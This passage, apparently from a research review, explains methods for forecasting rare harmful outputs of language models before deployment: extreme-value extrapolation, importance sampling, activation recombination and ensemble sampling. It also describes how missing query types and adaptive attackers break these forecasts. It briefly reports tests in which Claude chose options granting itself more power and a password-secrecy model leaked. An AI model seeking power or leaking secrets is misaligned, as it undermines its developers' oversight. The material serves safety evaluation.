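The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. On this scale, a straight line means −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

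For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. In base-ten logarithms, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, so it has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (test) | 4 | 0.0001 |
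| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |

Extrapolating the probabilities directly would not work. They rose a hundredfold from the first row to the second, and at that rate they would reach 1 at 100,000 queries and 100 at a million, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. For 100,000 queries, it would be about 0.06 if the riskiest of the 1,000 had been three times as dangerous, and about 0.003 if it had been a third as dangerous. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the test.

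A deployment can also be risky even when each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the hit formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk by combining the probabilities they measured with those from the line. The queries with the highest failure rates often contribute most of the risk, whereas the power law of repeated sampling came from the problems with the lowest success rates.

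### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write many queries that ask for dangerous information. For each of four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries as a test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to stand in for real use.

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The bell curve probably does worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about the riskiest ones.

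But the misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02.

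The calculation is also harder for realistic failures, because a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore had to sample 100 or 500 answers to each query and count the harmful ones, which takes at least a million answers for 10,000 queries. A sample of 100 also can't distinguish a probability of 10^−4 from one of 10^−6, since both will nearly always give a count of zero. The forecasts still predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful answer in more than half of its attempts.

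They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead Claude to choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that would give it more power. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. On questions where the harmful option had never been the more likely one during the test, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

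### A kind of query missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same method on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset's moderation data marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

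Those factors are for the least favourable deployment size and come from tests of only 44 prompts, less than half as many as in the smallest test by Jones and colleagues. A larger test might be much more accurate. But the errors for every model were underestimates, which is the dangerous kind of error, so the 34% rate of underestimates may not hold for other kinds of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum analyse where such errors come from. The riskiest of 1,000 test queries may be a one-in-5,000 query that turned up by luck. Treating it as one in 1,000 makes risk appear to grow too fast, so forecasts tend to be too high. That may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Errors also arise when the line bends beyond the range tested, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

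A missing kind of query is harder to deal with. If a share ε of all queries belongs to a rare and dangerous kind, the chance that a test of m queries contains none of them while a deployment of N contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the trick, while 100,000 user queries will almost certainly include it. If the test misses it, a line fitted to the test results describes only the ordinary queries and does not show that the trick exists. Fitting a different curve would not help, because the ordinary queries may carry no information about the trick.

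*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts under much easier conditions. It words each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways and uses a random 30% of the wordings to forecast the risk of the other 70%. Because the split is random, almost every request has some wordings in the test, so the forecast rarely covers an unfamiliar kind of request. The forecast also covers only about twice as many queries as the test.

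Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small part of a large set of queries to forecast the highest risks in the whole set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. For a model instructed to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. A gentler version cut the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. But they tested only the kinds of query they had trained on, so the method may not help with a trick nobody has thought of.

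### Making rare failures common enough to count

Developers can also search for inputs that cause failures and then correct for how unusual those inputs are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on networks with one to four layers, estimating how often a random input would make a network rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs.

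The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution. The same correction can estimate a base model's success rate from its trained version's answers. If one in ten of the sampled inputs gives the rare output, and each of those is a million times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is one in ten million.

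Wu and Hilton's other approach does not require finding an input that produces the rare output. One version records the network's internal activity just before its final step and splits each record into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, in which even very rare outputs can appear.

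Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random. Finding an input that gives one chosen number is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that number is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A harmful behaviour with a well-hidden trigger could pose the same problem, so the less accurate approach may still be useful.

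Wu and Hilton use these methods to answer a narrower question than Jones and colleagues do. Their inputs were random strings of tokens whose exact probabilities they knew, and their outputs were single tokens. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of what users will write, and most worrying failures take many steps. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to generate the inputs, which would give each input a known probability, but the result would then depend on how closely that model imitates real users.

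*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to longer answers. The method samples only from the original model and regularly moves its budget towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare failure, much as Go-Explore returns to promising states. Suppose one answer in 100 starts down a risky path, and one in 100 of those ends in failure. Continuing the risky starts many times could reveal the overall rate of one in 10,000 after several hundred attempts, where ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands. The method uses signals from the model's internal activity to choose which answers to continue, and it helps little if those signals do not identify the risky ones.

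*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure does not show how likely it is. A search may find an input so strange that no user would ever send it, and miss a more ordinary one that thousands of people will send.

### When users or models change

These estimates all assume a fixed set of users and a fixed model. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries change, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to its answers. Once someone finds a trick that works, others can copy it, so a query that was one in a billion last month may be common today. The rings that defeat KataGo are also rare in ordinary games of Go, but a player who knows the attack can create them on purpose.

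Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two groups of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ enormously in their riskiest members. If two queries in a million are of a dangerous kind missing from the test population, the averages hardly change, but a deployment of a million queries will probably contain at least one. In the password experiment, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test used only the mildest type of attack.

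Further training can change a model's failure rates just as quickly. A forecast for one version may be badly wrong for the next, even if the users stay the same. Measuring a loophole's exposure before training attempts to predict such changes, whereas a forecast from near misses assumes there are none.

### Checking forecasts against real use

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, because they needed to know the true answer to check them. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They think the same line could extend that far, but it could still bend beyond the thousandfold range they checked.

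Developers could test such forecasts on their own products. They would draw test queries at random from a limited release, forecast the number of failures with a range of uncertainty, and then compare the forecast with the failures found after 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many queries, and so on up to full use. They would also need a good independent way to find failures. If monitoring catches only half of them, a forecast of half the true number will look correct.

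Developers should test some forecasts under conditions where they are likely to fail. A developer could remove one type of query from the test and measure how far the forecast falls short when those queries are put back. The developer could also keep an old forecast after the model is updated or its users change, to learn how soon forecasts go out of date. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities during deployment, which would let a developer revise the forecast as riskier queries arrive.

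It would take many such trials to trust the method, especially for failures that must never happen. By the same 3/n rule, 30 independent forecasts without a serious underestimate would show only that such underestimates happen less than about 10% of the time.
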